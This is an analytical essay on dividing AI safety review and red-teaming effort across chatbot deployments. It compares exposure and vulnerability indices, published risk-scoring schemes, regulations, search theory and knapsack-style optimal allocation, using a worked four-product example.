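California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, regulates chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell them they are talking to an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to keep sexually explicit material away from them. The law as signed has no minimum number of users, so a start-up with a thousand users has the same duties as a company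 with a hundred million.

SB 243 identifies vulnerable users partly by age and partly by the kind of product, and neither matches v exactly. The tutor for teenagers has the highest v of the four products, but it may fall outside the law if it only teaches algebra. The law may cover the general assistant if people can form a relationship with it, even though its average v is low. Xu and colleagues' objection to lists of vulnerable groups also applies here, since the law protects a bereaved adult less than a contented sixteen-year-old.

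Giving all 20 weeks to the tutor averts 69.2 units. Among rules that give all the weeks to one product in this example, only the one that chooses the coding tool does worse. Dividing the weeks in proportion to v averts 142.2 units, with 11.2 weeks going to the tutor, 8.4 to the companion app, 0.3 to the assistant and 0.1 to the coding tool. This rule does well here because the two products with the most vulnerable users also account for two-thirds of the harm. But it gives the assistant, which has 100 units of expected harm, only about a day and a half of one reviewer's time.

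This rule can fail completely when one product is small. Suppose the company starts a pilot for people in crisis with 1,000 conversations a month and a v of 400. At one harmful reply per million conversations, its expected harm is 0.4 units a month. But it would have 85 per cent of total v, so the rule would give it 17 of the 20 weeks.

### Multiplying the two

When hazard rates are equal, multiplying E by v ranks the products by expected harm. The companion app ranks first with 150 units, and giving it all 20 weeks averts 129.7 of them. That is the most that can be averted by giving all the time to one product, but splitting the time equally, which requires no index, averts 134.6 units.

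Ranking deployments by a single number ignores diminishing returns. By a reviewer's twentieth week on the companion app, the easy repairs are done, and that week averts only 2.1 units. The same week spent on the assistant would avert 9.5 units if nobody had worked on it yet.

Dividing the weeks in proportion to expected harm gives the companion app 8.8 weeks, the assistant 5.8, the tutor 4.7 and the coding tool 0.7. This averts 162.6 units of harm, close to the 166.3 averted by the best possible division. How a team turns an index into a budget can therefore matter as much as which index it picks. For example, dividing the weeks in proportion to vulnerability averts more harm than giving them all to the deployment with the highest product.

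### Adding ranks and scores

A team that distrusts its estimates of E and v may still be confident about how its products rank on each. It may then be tempted to add each product's two ranks, with 1 as the highest priority.

| Deployment | Exposure rank | Vulnerability rank | Sum of ranks | Expected harm (units a month) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant | 1 | 3 | 4 | 100 |
| Companion app | 3 | 2 | 5 | 150 |
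| Tutor for teenagers | 4 | 1 | 5 | 80 |
| Coding tool | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 |

The companion app carries 1.5 times as much harm as the general assistant, because it has 30 times the user vulnerability (v) and one-twentieth of the traffic. It should therefore rank first, but the assistant does, because the assistant is two places ahead on exposure and only one place behind on vulnerability.

It is two places ahead only because the coding tool ranks between them. The coding tool accounts for less than 4 per cent of the harm, but if the company shut it down, the other three products would tie at 4 points each.

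Adding the actual values instead of the ranks does not fix this. Suppose the team divides each product's E by the highest E and each v by the highest v, then averages the two results. The assistant scores 0.513, the tutor 0.510, the companion app 0.400 and the coding tool 0.303. The companion app, which has the most expected harm, is now third.

Changing the weights doesn't help either. The companion app outranks the tutor only if a million extra conversations count for more than about 3.3 units of v, and it outranks the assistant only if they count for less than about 0.3. No weights meet both conditions, because a weighted sum favours products that are extreme on one dimension, and the companion app is fairly high on v with modest traffic. Adding the logarithms of E and v does work, since that gives the same order as multiplying them.

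### CORTEX

Published scoring schemes for AI risk also add. Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, drew on more than 1,200 incidents to sort AI failures into 29 groups, such as prompt injection, false outputs and leaks of personal data. They give each group a likelihood from 0 to 5, according to how often it appears in the AI Incident Database, and an impact from 1 to 5. A curve turns likelihood × impact into a number U between 0 and 1. The final score adds U to five features of the deployment:

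$$\text{score} = 0.35\,U + 0.15\,C + 0.15\,G + 0.10\,T + 0.10\,X + 0.15\,R$$

C is the social sensitivity of the setting, and assessors raise it for systems aimed at children, patients or marginalised people. G reflects regulation and governance, T the technical attack surface, and R the risk left after safeguards. X (which Muhammad and colleagues write as E) is environmental exposure, which covers factors such as public access and cross-border use rather than the number of conversations. Organisations can change the default weights.

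This covers far more than exposure and vulnerability, and an auditor can trace every score back to its parts. But because the parts are added together, a failure with a likelihood of zero can still get a substantial score. For a general-purpose public assistant, Muhammad and colleagues give "UI-induced overtrust" and "feedback loop abuse" a likelihood of zero, yet both score 0.438 because the five deployment features contribute that much whatever the failure is. The highest of the 29 scores, for discriminatory outcomes, is 0.770. A minimum score has some merit when a zero only means that few people have reported the problem. But a team that divided its time in proportion to these scores would give a failure it had rated as never happening more than half as much time as the one it had rated worst.

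The scores also differ little between deployments. False outputs from the general assistant score 0.705. The same failure in a healthcare diagnostic assistant scores 0.830 with the default values that Muhammad and colleagues suggest for that deployment. If an assessor also raised the impact from 3 to the maximum of 5, the score would reach 0.88, a quarter above the general assistant's. Raising C across its whole default range, from 0.6 to 0.9, adds only 0.045. The score cannot reflect a thirtyfold difference in v, like the one between the companion app and the assistant.

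Muhammad and colleagues intend the curve for U to make frequent, severe failures stand out disproportionately, but their published values fit 1 − exp(−0.12 × likelihood × impact), which rises more slowly as likelihood × impact grows. Raising likelihood × impact from 5 to 10 adds 0.25 to U, while raising it from 20 to 25 adds only 0.04.

G is also odd because an organisation gets a higher value, and therefore a higher risk score, if its processes are externally audited than if they are merely documented. This may make sense for identifying which systems face the most legal scrutiny, but using it to decide where the next reviewer should go favours products that others are already watching. CORTEX's simulation reruns each score 10,000 times with slightly different inputs, which tests the inputs but not whether they should be added together.

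### Gini indices of AI harm

Another approach tries to avoid arbitrary scores. Incident databases often rate severity in ordered levels, and nobody knows whether the step from level 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) proposes ranking harms with a version of the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. An ordinary Gini index is 0 when everyone has the same income and approaches 1 when one person has all of it.

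Giudici and colleagues used 1,498 incidents from the MIT AI Incident Tracker. The tracker rates each incident for ten kinds of harm, and for each kind it rates the direct harm, the indirect harm and the harm that someone could infer from the description. For each kind of harm, Giudici and colleagues counted how many incidents fell at each of five severity levels on each of these three pathways. One of their two main indices is

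$$R_D = \frac{1}{2dn^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sqrt{\sum_{s=1}^{d}\left(\frac{a_{is}-a_{js}}{\bar a_s}\right)^2}$$

Here $a_{is}$ is the number of incidents at severity level i on pathway s, $\bar a_s$ is the average number per level on that pathway, n is the number of levels (5), and d is the number of pathways (3). The formula measures how much the incident counts differ between each pair of severity levels.

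Environmental harm came first with 0.461, followed by harm to infrastructure (0.459), property (0.450) and physical harm (0.438). Malicious content came last with 0.359. When Giudici and colleagues looked at direct harm alone, using a simpler measure of how far the ratings leaned towards the severe end, malicious content came first and environmental harm last.

The reversal follows from the formula, which uses the number of incidents at each level but not the levels themselves. R_D would be 0.462 whether every incident were at level 1 or every incident were at level 5. Environmental harm tops the list at 0.461 because its direct ratings are concentrated at the low end, meaning that almost every incident in the tracker did almost no environmental damage. A kind of harm whose incidents were spread evenly over all five levels would score zero, despite being far more severe on average than environmental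 harm.

Giudici and colleagues warn that a high index value does not by itself mean greater severity, more frequent harm or more people affected, and they recommend using the index alongside other evidence. They suggest that it may still help identify harms that "warrant closer examination" when setting priorities. The paper's simpler severity measure is more useful for dividing safety effort. Both measures rank kinds of harm across incidents worldwide, so a company would need severity ratings for each of its own products before it could apply either measure to them.

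### Grids and double thresholds

A grid rates two dimensions separately, each as high or low. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) sorts AI risks by urgency and potential consequences. Urgency depends on how much harm is already happening, how fast it spreads and how much time there is to intervene. Consequences depend on how far the harm could reach, how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it.

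| | Localised, correctable consequences | Widespread or hard-to-reverse consequences |
|---|---|---|
| More urgent | Respond fast and contain the harm | Evaluate before deployment and keep the means to intervene |
| Less urgent | Routine management and periodic review | Monitor over the long term and adjust early |

Each box in the grid has its own kind of response, which a single score can't indicate. A harm that builds up over months, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, requires following people over time, and a rapid-response team would be of little use. The World Internet Conference expects risks to move between boxes as capabilities spread and safeguards improve. But it sets no numerical boundaries, so two teams could put the same risk in different boxes. The grid also doesn't specify how many reviewers each box should get.

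The same kind of grid for exposure and vulnerability is little help with the four products. With cutoffs at 50 million conversations and a v of 10, the assistant and the coding tool share the box for high exposure and low vulnerability, although one carries eight times the harm of the other. The companion app and the tutor share the box for low exposure and high vulnerability, and the other two boxes are empty. If the team uses vulnerability as the tie-breaker and gives the companion app and the tutor ten weeks each, it averts 145.4 units. If it favours exposure, it averts 70.8. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox has criticised risk matrices for giving very different risks the same rating.

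Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, combines two thresholds in its first codes on illegal content, which took effect in March 2025 under the Online Safety Act. A service is "large" if it has more than seven million monthly UK users, and "multi-risk" if it has a medium or high risk of at least two kinds of illegal harm. Some measures apply to services that meet either condition, while others, such as an internal function that checks whether safety measures work, apply only to services that meet both.

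The choice between "either" and "both" matters a great deal when larger products carry less risk. Requiring both high exposure and high vulnerability would select none of the four products, while accepting either would select all of them. Ofcom's second condition also counts kinds of harm without weighing how serious they are. A service with two medium risks is multi-risk, while one with a single very high risk is not, although Ofcom's separate measures for particular harms may still apply to it.

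### What companies disclose

Microsoft's published rules require a Sensitive Uses review for any of its AI systems whose foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. Any one of these is enough. The companion app and the tutor would probably qualify, despite having few users, because of the risk of psychological injury. The rule determines which projects get a review, but not how many hours each should get.

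The first lesson Microsoft's red team gives in *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2025) is to understand what a system can do and where people will use it. The same language model might help with creative writing in one product and summarise patient records in another, where a mistake could do much more damage. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise testers to begin with the harm that could follow and then look for ways to cause it. This supports taking v seriously when planning a test, but the guidance covers how to test a product after somebody has chosen it.

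OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have all published safety frameworks. According to the World Internet Conference, these frameworks classify risks by a model's capabilities and set thresholds for dangerous ones. A company can use such a framework to decide how carefully to treat a new model, but not to rank an assistant, a companion app and a tutor that all run on the same model, because all three have the same underlying capabilities.

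None of the four companies appears to have published criteria for dividing red-teamers or reviewers among its products. Their published material covers single alerts or total volumes. For example, OpenAI's plan for paging staff ranks alerts by severity, and Anthropic's review figures cover its internal agents. The companies may well have internal rules for customer products, but outsiders cannot tell whether those rules resemble the ones above or whether teams simply work on whichever product drew the latest complaint.

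### The case for a simple index

On the four products, the results of the rules that give each product a number are as follows.

| Index | Top-ranked product | Harm averted with all 20 weeks on it (units) | Harm averted with weeks in proportion (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | General assistant | 86.5 | 86.6 |
| Vulnerability | Tutor for teenagers | 69.2 | 142.2 |
| Added ranks | General assistant | 86.5 | 139.6 |
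| Average of scaled E and v | General assistant | 86.5 | 139.7 |
| Exposure × vulnerability | Companion app | 129.7 | 162.6 |

When ranks are added, the top product on each dimension gets four points, the next gets three, and so on. Dividing the weeks in proportion to total points gives the assistant six weeks, the companion app and the tutor five each, and the coding tool four.

Ranking by the product of E and v does much better in the example, but the example assumes that the team knows v. Suppose the team's values of v are badly wrong, and a harmful reply does one unit of damage in every deployment. Total harm is then 167 units. A team that divides its time by exposure averts 100.9 units, while one that divides it by the product of E and the mistaken v averts 52.0. Exposure is therefore a poor index when users differ as much as they do in the example, but a good one when the estimated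 differences are mostly errors.

Exposure is also cheap to update every day, and an auditor can recompute it from the company's logs without reading anyone's conversations.

A simple index is also harder to dispute inside a company. The head of a product has good reason to dispute that its users are lonely if that finding would bring in a team that might restrict features, but would find it harder to dispute the number of conversations last month.

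Even a count of users can be disputed. Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026) describes a challenge by Technius, which runs the adult video site Stripchat, to its designation under the DSA. Technius had reported about 31 million monthly EU users after removing 49 per cent of its visitor count as people who looked at one page and left. The Commission replied that the count already excluded most such visitors, restored the 49 per cent, and arrived at about 62 million. The threshold for designation, 45 million, lay between the two figures.

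In August 2024, after the designation, Technius revised its method and produced a third figure of about 37 million for the same period. On 14 October 2026 the General Court held that the new figure came too late, because the decision had to rest on the data the Commission had at the time. The court also accepted that the law prescribes no method for counting users. Companies therefore have some freedom to choose one, and the Commission can reject the result if it gives reasons.

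So even a head count can be off by a factor of two, and the people who produce it may gain from a low figure. But the dispute was over one step in one calculation, which both sides could identify and a court could rule on. A dispute over CORTEX could involve likelihood, impact, five features of the deployment and six weights. A company that disliked its score could adjust several of these slightly, and nobody could say which change was wrong.

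## The best allocation when several dimensions count

The best division of the team's 20 weeks averts 166.3 units of harm a month, compared with 162.6 when the weeks are divided in proportion to expected harm. To find the best division, the team has to know how much harm one more week of work would avert in each product, which depends on responsiveness as well as exposure, hazard rate and vulnerability.

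### Deriving the optimum

Let $H_i$ be the expected harm in deployment i, $k_i$ its responsiveness, and $m_i$ the number of weeks it receives. With M weeks to spend, the team wants to maximise

$$\sum_i H_i\left(1-e^{-k_i m_i}\right)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i m_i = M,\;\; m_i \ge 0$$

The marginal benefit of a deployment is the slope of its term in the sum:

$$k_i H_i e^{-k_i m_i}$$

It starts at $k_iH_i$ and falls as the team works. Suppose another week would avert 8 units in one product and 5 in another. Moving a little time from the second to the first then averts more harm in total. The team can keep making such moves until every product that receives time has the same marginal benefit, λ. A product whose marginal benefit starts below λ gets nothing, because even its first hour would avert less than the last hour spent elsewhere. Setting the marginal benefit equal to λ and solving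 for the number of weeks gives

$$m_i=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{k_i}\ln\dfrac{k_iH_i}{\lambda} & \text{if } k_iH_i>\lambda\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

λ is whatever value makes the weeks add up to M. Since returns diminish in every product, an allocation that no small move can improve is also the best one overall.

In the example k is 0.1 everywhere, so the marginal benefits start at 10 units a week for the assistant, 15 for the companion app, 1.2 for the coding tool and 8 for the tutor. If all four received time, λ would have to be 3.7, and the formula would give the coding tool minus 11 weeks. The team therefore drops the coding tool and solves again for the other three:

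$$10\left[\ln\frac{10}{\lambda}+\ln\frac{15}{\lambda}+\ln\frac{8}{\lambda}\right]=20$$

This gives a λ of about 5.46.

| Deployment | Weeks in proportion to expected harm | Best number of weeks | Harm left under the best allocation (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant | 5.8 | 6.1 | 54.6 |
| Companion app | 8.8 | 10.1 | 54.6 |
| Coding tool | 0.7 | 0 | 12.0 |
| Tutor for teenagers | 4.7 | 3.8 | 54.6 |

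When the products are equally responsive, the optimum brings the three most harmful ones down to the same level. The proportional rule gives too little to the companion app and too much to the tutor and the coding tool, but it loses only about 2 per cent. The team can also work in whole weeks, since six, ten and four weeks avert almost exactly as much harm as the unrounded optimum.

λ also tells the company what extra staff are worth. A 21st week would avert about 5.4 units, and a manager can compare that with the cost of hiring. A week on the small pilot for people in crisis, to which ranking by vulnerability gave 17 of the 20 weeks, would avert less than 0.04 units. The optimum gives the pilot nothing, unless the company guarantees every product some minimum on grounds of fairness.

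### The same problem at sea

Naval planners solved this allocation problem long before AI monitoring existed. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (Hong, 2026) traces the theory of optimal search to a US Navy research group that looked for efficient ways to find hostile submarines in the Second World War. The US Coast Guard's search-planning software is still based on that theory. Koopman (1957) treated the distribution of search effort as an extension of his 1953 paper on distributing effort in general, and *The Theory of Search* recast the problem as convex programming so that planners could use the methods of linear programming.

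In the search problem, a target lies in one of several cells of sea, and the searcher assigns each cell a probability of containing it. More effort in a cell raises the chance of finding the target if it is there. In monitoring, the probability corresponds to a deployment's expected harm, and the chance of detection corresponds to the share of that harm that the team removes.

The exponential curve also comes from search. Braga (1974), in *An Introduction to Search Theory*, derives it for a ship that crosses a cell on random paths. Let B(z) be the chance that the ship has found the target after effort z, and let W be the width that its sensor sweeps. A little more effort, Δz, helps only if the ship has not found the target already:

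$$B(z+\Delta z)=B(z)+\left[1-B(z)\right]W\,\Delta z$$

As Δz shrinks, this becomes a differential equation whose solution is

$$B(z)=1-e^{-Wz}$$

A ship that steered perfect parallel lanes would never search the same water twice, so its chance of success would rise in a straight line until it had covered the cell. Braga therefore regards the exponential as a conservative estimate. Red-teamers who work independently resemble the ship on random paths, because they keep finding faults that others have already found. A team that shares a list of everything it has tried should do better than the exponential, at least at first.

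In Braga's example, a target is hidden in one of four cells, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With the same total effort, searching only the most likely cell finds the target 35 per cent of the time, dividing effort evenly finds it 39 per cent of the time, and dividing effort in proportion to probability finds it 44 per cent of the time. The optimal allocation raises this to 46 per cent and puts no effort into the fourth cell, which Braga admits "does not seem very wise at a first sight".

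The searcher can reach this optimum without solving for λ. Each failed search of a cell makes it less likely that the target is there, so the searcher recalculates the probabilities and always searches the cell where the target is currently most likely to be. *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023) describes the general version as gradually lowering the minimum rate of return at which a location receives effort.

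On the four products, this procedure spends the first 4.1 weeks entirely on the companion app, by which point the app's marginal benefit equals the assistant's. The two then share the time equally until 8.5 weeks have passed, when the tutor joins them. The coding tool would get no time until week 66. If a manager cuts the budget halfway through the month, the team has still averted as much harm as it could have in the time it had. If the manager adds weeks, the team continues with the same procedure.

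All of this assumes that H and k are known. Hong shows that a plan can be optimal under the searcher's own probabilities and still have a lower true chance of success than another plan. A safety team with wrong estimates faces the same problem until it improves them.

### When harm is slow to respond

So far k has been equal everywhere, so expected harm alone has determined which product the team turns to first. Now suppose the companion app's k is 0.02 instead of 0.1, because its harmful replies have no common fault to repair. The first week there would avert about 2 per cent of the harm instead of 9.5 per cent.

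The companion app still has 150 units of expected harm, more than any other product, but its marginal benefit now starts at 3 units a week, compared with 10 for the assistant and 8 for the tutor. The best allocation gives the assistant 11.1 weeks, the tutor 8.9 and the companion app none, averting 114.2 units. Dividing the weeks in proportion to expected harm still gives the companion app 8.8 weeks and averts only 99.1 units.

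The companion app narrowly misses getting any time, since λ in this case is 3.29. It would get a little if the team had 22 weeks instead of 20. An allocation of zero means that the team has better uses for its present budget, and a new tool or one more reviewer can change that. If better tools raised the app's k, developing them might be worth more than any amount of ordinary review.

A more responsive product should sometimes get less time. If the companion app's k were 0.5, its first week would avert 59 units, but the optimum would give it only 5.7 weeks, compared with 10.1 weeks when k is 0.1. By then the team would have removed 94 per cent of the app's harm, and further time would avert more harm on other products.

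Hong gives a neat example of the same effect. The target is equally likely to be in either of two cells, but effort works twice as fast in the second. If T is the total effort, and T is at least 0.35, the best plan is

$$\text{first cell: } \tfrac{2}{3}T-\tfrac{1}{3}\ln 2\qquad \text{second cell: } \tfrac{1}{3}T+\tfrac{1}{3}\ln 2$$

Whether the fast, easier cell or the slow, harder cell should get more depends on the budget, T. When T is small, the fast cell gets more. The two get equal shares at a T of about 1.4, and when T is very large, the slow cell gets nearly twice as much as the fast one.

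A ranking by E × h × v cannot reflect any of this because it omits k. US homeland security analysts used a formula that multiplied the probability of an attack, its chance of success and its consequences. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, recall critics' similar complaint that this formula did not show the costs and benefits of a decision-maker's options.

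### Reading flags

The curve above describes work that reduces a deployment's hazard rate, such as finding and repairing faults. Reading flagged conversations instead has constant returns until the team has read them all, because each flag takes about the same time to read and the hundredth from a product is on average as useful as the first.

This is the knapsack problem, in which someone chooses items of different weight and value for a bag with a weight limit. *Discrete-Variable Extremum Problems* (Dantzig, 1957) is an early reference on solving such problems with linear programming. *A Branch and Bound Algorithm for the Knapsack Problem* (Kolesar, 1967) states the rule for items that can be divided, which is to sort them by value per unit of weight, from highest to lowest, and load as much as possible of each in turn until the bag is full.

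A deployment's conversations can be treated as one divisible item. Its value is the harm in the conversations, E × h × v, and its weight is the effort needed to review them, which is proportional to exposure, E. Exposure cancels when value is divided by weight, so the harm covered per unit of effort depends only on h × v. The team should therefore start with the deployment where h × v is highest. Exposure determines how soon the team runs out of conversations to review there.

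In the earlier example, 20 reviewer-weeks were enough to read 10,000 flags, which covers 10 million conversations at one flag per thousand. The team reads flags in order of h × v, starting with all of the tutor's (2 million conversations), then all of the companion app's (5 million), and then as many of the assistant's as time allows (3 million). These conversations contain 80, 150 and 3 units of harm respectively, or 233 in total. Sampling in proportion to traffic would cover about 20 units, and reading only the assistant's flags would cover 10.

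Both the ordered search and the proportional sample find about ten harmful replies, because the hazard rate is the same in every product. But the replies found by the ordered search do more than ten times as much damage as those in the proportional sample. A team that reported only the number of problems it found would see no difference between the two methods.

The cancellation is exact only when flag rates and reading times are the same across deployments. If the companion app's monitor raised many false alarms, for example by flagging one conversation in 20, the app would produce 250,000 flags instead of 5,000, and reading one of them would be worth less than reading one of the assistant's flags. The correct index is harm per hour of reading, which equals h × v only under that condition.

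### Red-teaming

A red-team exercise takes roughly the same effort whatever the product's traffic. If its findings lead to repairs, every later conversation in the product benefits, so exposure gets full weight in the allocation. On the exponential curve with a k of 0.1, a four-week exercise removes about 33 per cent of a product's harm, which is 49 units in the companion app, 33 in the assistant, 26 in the tutor and 4 in the coding tool.

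| Use of effort | Index | Order of priority |
|---|---|---|
| Reading flags at equal cost | h × v | Tutor, companion app, assistant, coding tool |
| Red-team exercise with equal k | E × h × v | Companion app, assistant, tutor, coding tool |
| The same exercise when the companion app's k is 0.02 | k × E × h × v | Assistant, tutor, companion app, coding tool |

The tutor ranks first for having reviewers read flags and third for an ordinary red-team exercise. Reading the assistant's 100,000 flags would take 200 reviewer-weeks, which makes the task nearly hopeless, but one good fix to the assistant reaches 100 million conversations a month.

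A team that can both read flags and make repairs has to choose between these tasks as well as between products. Suppose that k is again 0.1 everywhere, and that acting on a flag undoes half of the harm in that conversation, for instance when someone contacts the user before they act on bad advice. Suppose also that repairs make harmful replies rarer but don't change the number of flags. A week of reading then averts 10 units in the tutor and 7.5 in the companion app. The best plan spends four weeks reading the tutor's flags, ten weeks repairing the companion app and six repairing the assistant. It averts 179.9 units, compared with at most 166.3 for repairs alone and 116.5 for reading alone. No single ranking of the four products would produce this plan, because the tutor gets only reading while the companion app and assistant get only repairs.

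The two tools also affect each other's value within a product. Once repairs have removed a third of the companion app's harm, reading its flags can undo a third less harm. Adding the separate benefits of repair and reading would count that third twice.

Monthly figures also favour reading over repair, because the team has to read new flags every month but a repair may last until the next model. If repairs lasted a year, the team should judge a week of repair by the harm it would avert over that year, and it would move more time from reading to repair.

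### Prevention and response

*Optimizing Preventive and Reactive Defense Resource Allocation with Uncertain Sensor Signals* (Shojaeighadikolaei, Xu and Paarporn, 2025) describes a close parallel in computer security. A defender first spends part of a budget on hardening computers against attack. Imperfect alarms then indicate which computers an attacker has compromised, and the defender spends the rest on cleaning them up.

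They solve the clean-up step exactly. In the simplest case, with no clean-up capacity in place beforehand, computer i should get this much of the response budget R:

$$X_i = R\,\frac{\sqrt{v_i\,\gamma_i\,\epsilon_i}}{\sum_j\sqrt{v_j\,\gamma_j\,\epsilon_j}}$$

Here $v_i$ is the cost of leaving the computer compromised per unit of time, $\gamma_i$ is the probability that it is compromised given the alarm, and $\epsilon_i$ reflects how much extra spending speeds up recovery. A computer with four times the expected cost gets twice the money. The formula has a square root instead of a logarithm because recovery time in this model falls along a different curve.

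The shape of the curve may matter less than this suggests. If the harm left in each of the four products after m weeks were 10H/(10 + m), the same general form as their recovery curve, the best allocation would be 6.0 weeks for the assistant, 9.6 for the companion app, 4.3 for the tutor and none for the coding tool. Each is within half a week of the exponential answer. In *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, de Guenin (1961) had already extended the search solution beyond the exponential because he thought the exponential realistic for many military purposes but not for others.

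There is no such formula for the split between prevention and response. Shojaeighadikolaei and colleagues have to find the best split numerically, because the problem is not convex and an allocation that no small change improves may not be the best. They find that a defender with better alarms should move money towards prevention, because reliable alarms make each unit of clean-up money more effective and the defender needs less of it. Their proof is informal, though their numerical solutions for one budget agree with it.

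The best split can also be all or nothing. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models attacks on the financial system, with a budget divided between detection and prevention. In this model, detection also deflects attacks in a way that makes extreme losses worse, and the whole budget should go to prevention above a certain level of attacker capability.

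### When one index is exactly right

Scoring each deployment with a single number gives the best allocation if the score equals the marginal benefit per hour of the team's time and four other conditions hold. The team must have only one way to use its time, work on one deployment must not affect the others, the time must be finely divisible, and there must be only one budget. Where returns diminish, the team also has to update the score as it works, as Braga's searcher does. For reading flags, h × v can stay fixed until a product has no flags left.

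If the tools don't interfere with each other, the team can still use an index with several tools by scoring each combination of tool and product separately. The list for the four products would have eight entries instead of four. When the remaining conditions fail, the problem is harder to fix by making the list longer.

### Repairs to a shared model

All four products run on the same model, so a repair to it can lower the hazard rate in all of them. The repair's total benefit is the sum of its benefits in each product.

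Suppose that half of each product's harm comes from faults in the shared model and half from the product's own instructions, features and design. The shared faults then cause 171 units of harm a month, and only work on the model removes them, again with a k of 0.1. If the shared model is treated as a fifth place to spend time, its starting marginal benefit is 17.1 units per week of work, higher than that of any product. The best allocation is 13.5 weeks on the shared model, 5.3 on the companion app and 1.2 on the assistant, which averts 163.2 units. A team that worked only on product-specific faults could avert at most 83.2 units.

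Adding a fifth line works here because shared and local faults are neatly separate. In practice, a team often finds a shared fault while testing one product, and the fault may be easiest to find in one product but do the most damage in another. For example, testers might run thousands of automatic checks on the coding tool in a day and discover that the model makes up sources when a user presses it, which is a much bigger problem in the tutor. Testers who chose products by expected harm would never test the coding tool.

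Separate budgets make this worse. A two-week repair that removed 5 per cent of the harm in every product would avert 17.1 units, well above the 10.9 that two weeks are worth at a λ of 5.46. But only 7.5 of those units would come from the companion app, 5 from the assistant, 4 from the tutor and 0.6 from the coding tool. If each product had its own reviewers, and they considered only that product's users, no team would make the repair.

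A shared change can also do harm. Making the model more cautious for teenagers may lead it to refuse reasonable questions from adults, and the company should subtract any resulting harm from the total.

### Projects that cannot be divided

A ten-week audit of a whole product may be of little use if the team stops after five weeks. Suppose the team has 20 weeks. An audit of the companion app would take 12 weeks and avert 72 units of harm, while audits of the assistant and the tutor would each take ten weeks and avert 50 units. The companion app's audit averts the most harm per week (6 units against 5), but it would leave only eight weeks, too few for either of the others. Auditing the assistant and the tutor instead would fill the 20 weeks and avert 100 units.

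Kolesar's example has seven items and a weight limit of 100. If the items could be divided, the best load would be worth 140. With whole items, the best load is worth 133, and it leaves out an item with one of the better ratios of value to weight to make room for the item with the worst.

Ranking by ratio can fail badly when one project is very large. A one-week project that averts 10 units ranks above a 20-week project that averts 190, and choosing it leaves too little time for the other. *The Product Knapsack Problem* (2019) notes that the ranking has a guaranteed minimum performance only if the chooser also considers taking the single most valuable project alone. The better of these two options is always worth at least half the optimum, because the projects that fit when taken in ranked order, plus the first one that doesn't, are together worth at least as much as the best possible selection.

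A ranking is much more reliable when there are many small projects. *0-1 Knapsack in Nearly Quadratic Time* (2023) shows that, when weights (here, weeks of work) are whole numbers, the number of items that differ between the best choice and the ranked one is at most twice the weight of the heaviest item. If no project takes more than two weeks, at most four projects can differ, however long the list is. Splitting a ten-week audit into stages that are useful by themselves therefore makes a ranking more reliable.

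### Several constraints at once

A team's reviewer-weeks might consist of 15 weeks of engineers' time and five weeks of clinicians' time, and a project for the companion app might need both. The project's benefit per week is then ambiguous, because a clinician's week may be far scarcer than an engineer's. The natural remedy is to weight each kind of time by its own λ and rank projects by benefit divided by the weighted total of weeks they need. This gives the optimum for divisible work with diminishing returns, but *Methods for the Solution of the Multidimensional 0/1 Knapsack Problem* states that it generally does not for projects that must be done whole or not at all.

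Rules about coverage have a similar effect. In *Resource-Aware Layered Intrusion Detection Allocation Model*, Pădurean, Genge and Bolboacă (2026) use a computer to choose how closely to monitor each of six devices on a network. The four levels of monitoring use 1, 2, 4 and 7 units of resources and detect 20, 50, 80 and 95 per cent of attacks. Three critical devices must have at least the second level, and one of them can't have more than the third.

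A budget of 5 units is too small, because any plan that obeys the rules needs at least 9. A budget of 10 leaves only one unit to allocate freely. One critical device then gets closer monitoring than a non-critical device whose importance times probability of attack is 22 times as high, although ranking by that product would put the non-critical device first.

Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?*, also points out that the benefits of different projects may be uncertain and correlated. A ranking scores each project separately, so it doesn't show when two of them are likely to fail together. Cox recommends choosing the set of projects as a whole, as an investor chooses a portfolio.

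Correlation between projects makes no difference to a team that cares only about average harm, because expected benefits add up whether or not the projects tend to fail together. It matters if the team also wants to avoid a month in which every project fails. Suppose that projects A and B each avert 60 units of harm if a new classifier works, which has a 50 per cent chance, and that project C has a separate 50 per cent chance of averting 56. If the team can run only two projects and ranks them by expected benefit, it picks A and B, which avert 60 units on average but nothing half of the time. A and C avert 58 on average, and both fail only one time in four.

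## How correlation between exposure and vulnerability changes the answer

Correlation between exposure and vulnerability, unlike correlation between projects, changes the average amount of harm and which deployments cause most of it. It also determines whether a team can safely rank its products by traffic alone.

### The same numbers paired two ways

The four exposures from the example (100, 60, 5 and 2 million conversations a month) and the four values of v (40, 30, 1 and 0.2) can be matched in two new ways. In one company the busiest product has the most vulnerable users, and in the other it has the least vulnerable. The hazard rate is still one harmful reply per million conversations.

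| Exposure (million conversations a month) | v, high with high | Expected harm (units) | v, high with low | Expected harm (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 4,000 | 0.2 | 20 |
| 60 | 30 | 1,800 | 1 | 60 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 30 | 150 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 40 | 80 |

When vulnerability rises with exposure, ranking the deployments by exposure, vulnerability or their product gives the same order. When vulnerability falls as exposure rises, ranking by exposure puts the least harmful deployment first and orders only one of the six pairs correctly, while ranking by vulnerability orders five correctly. Adding the two ranks then gives every deployment 5 points, which leaves them all tied.

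The pairing also changes the total harm, which is 5,805 units a month at the first company and 310 at the second, although both have the same traffic and the same four values of v.

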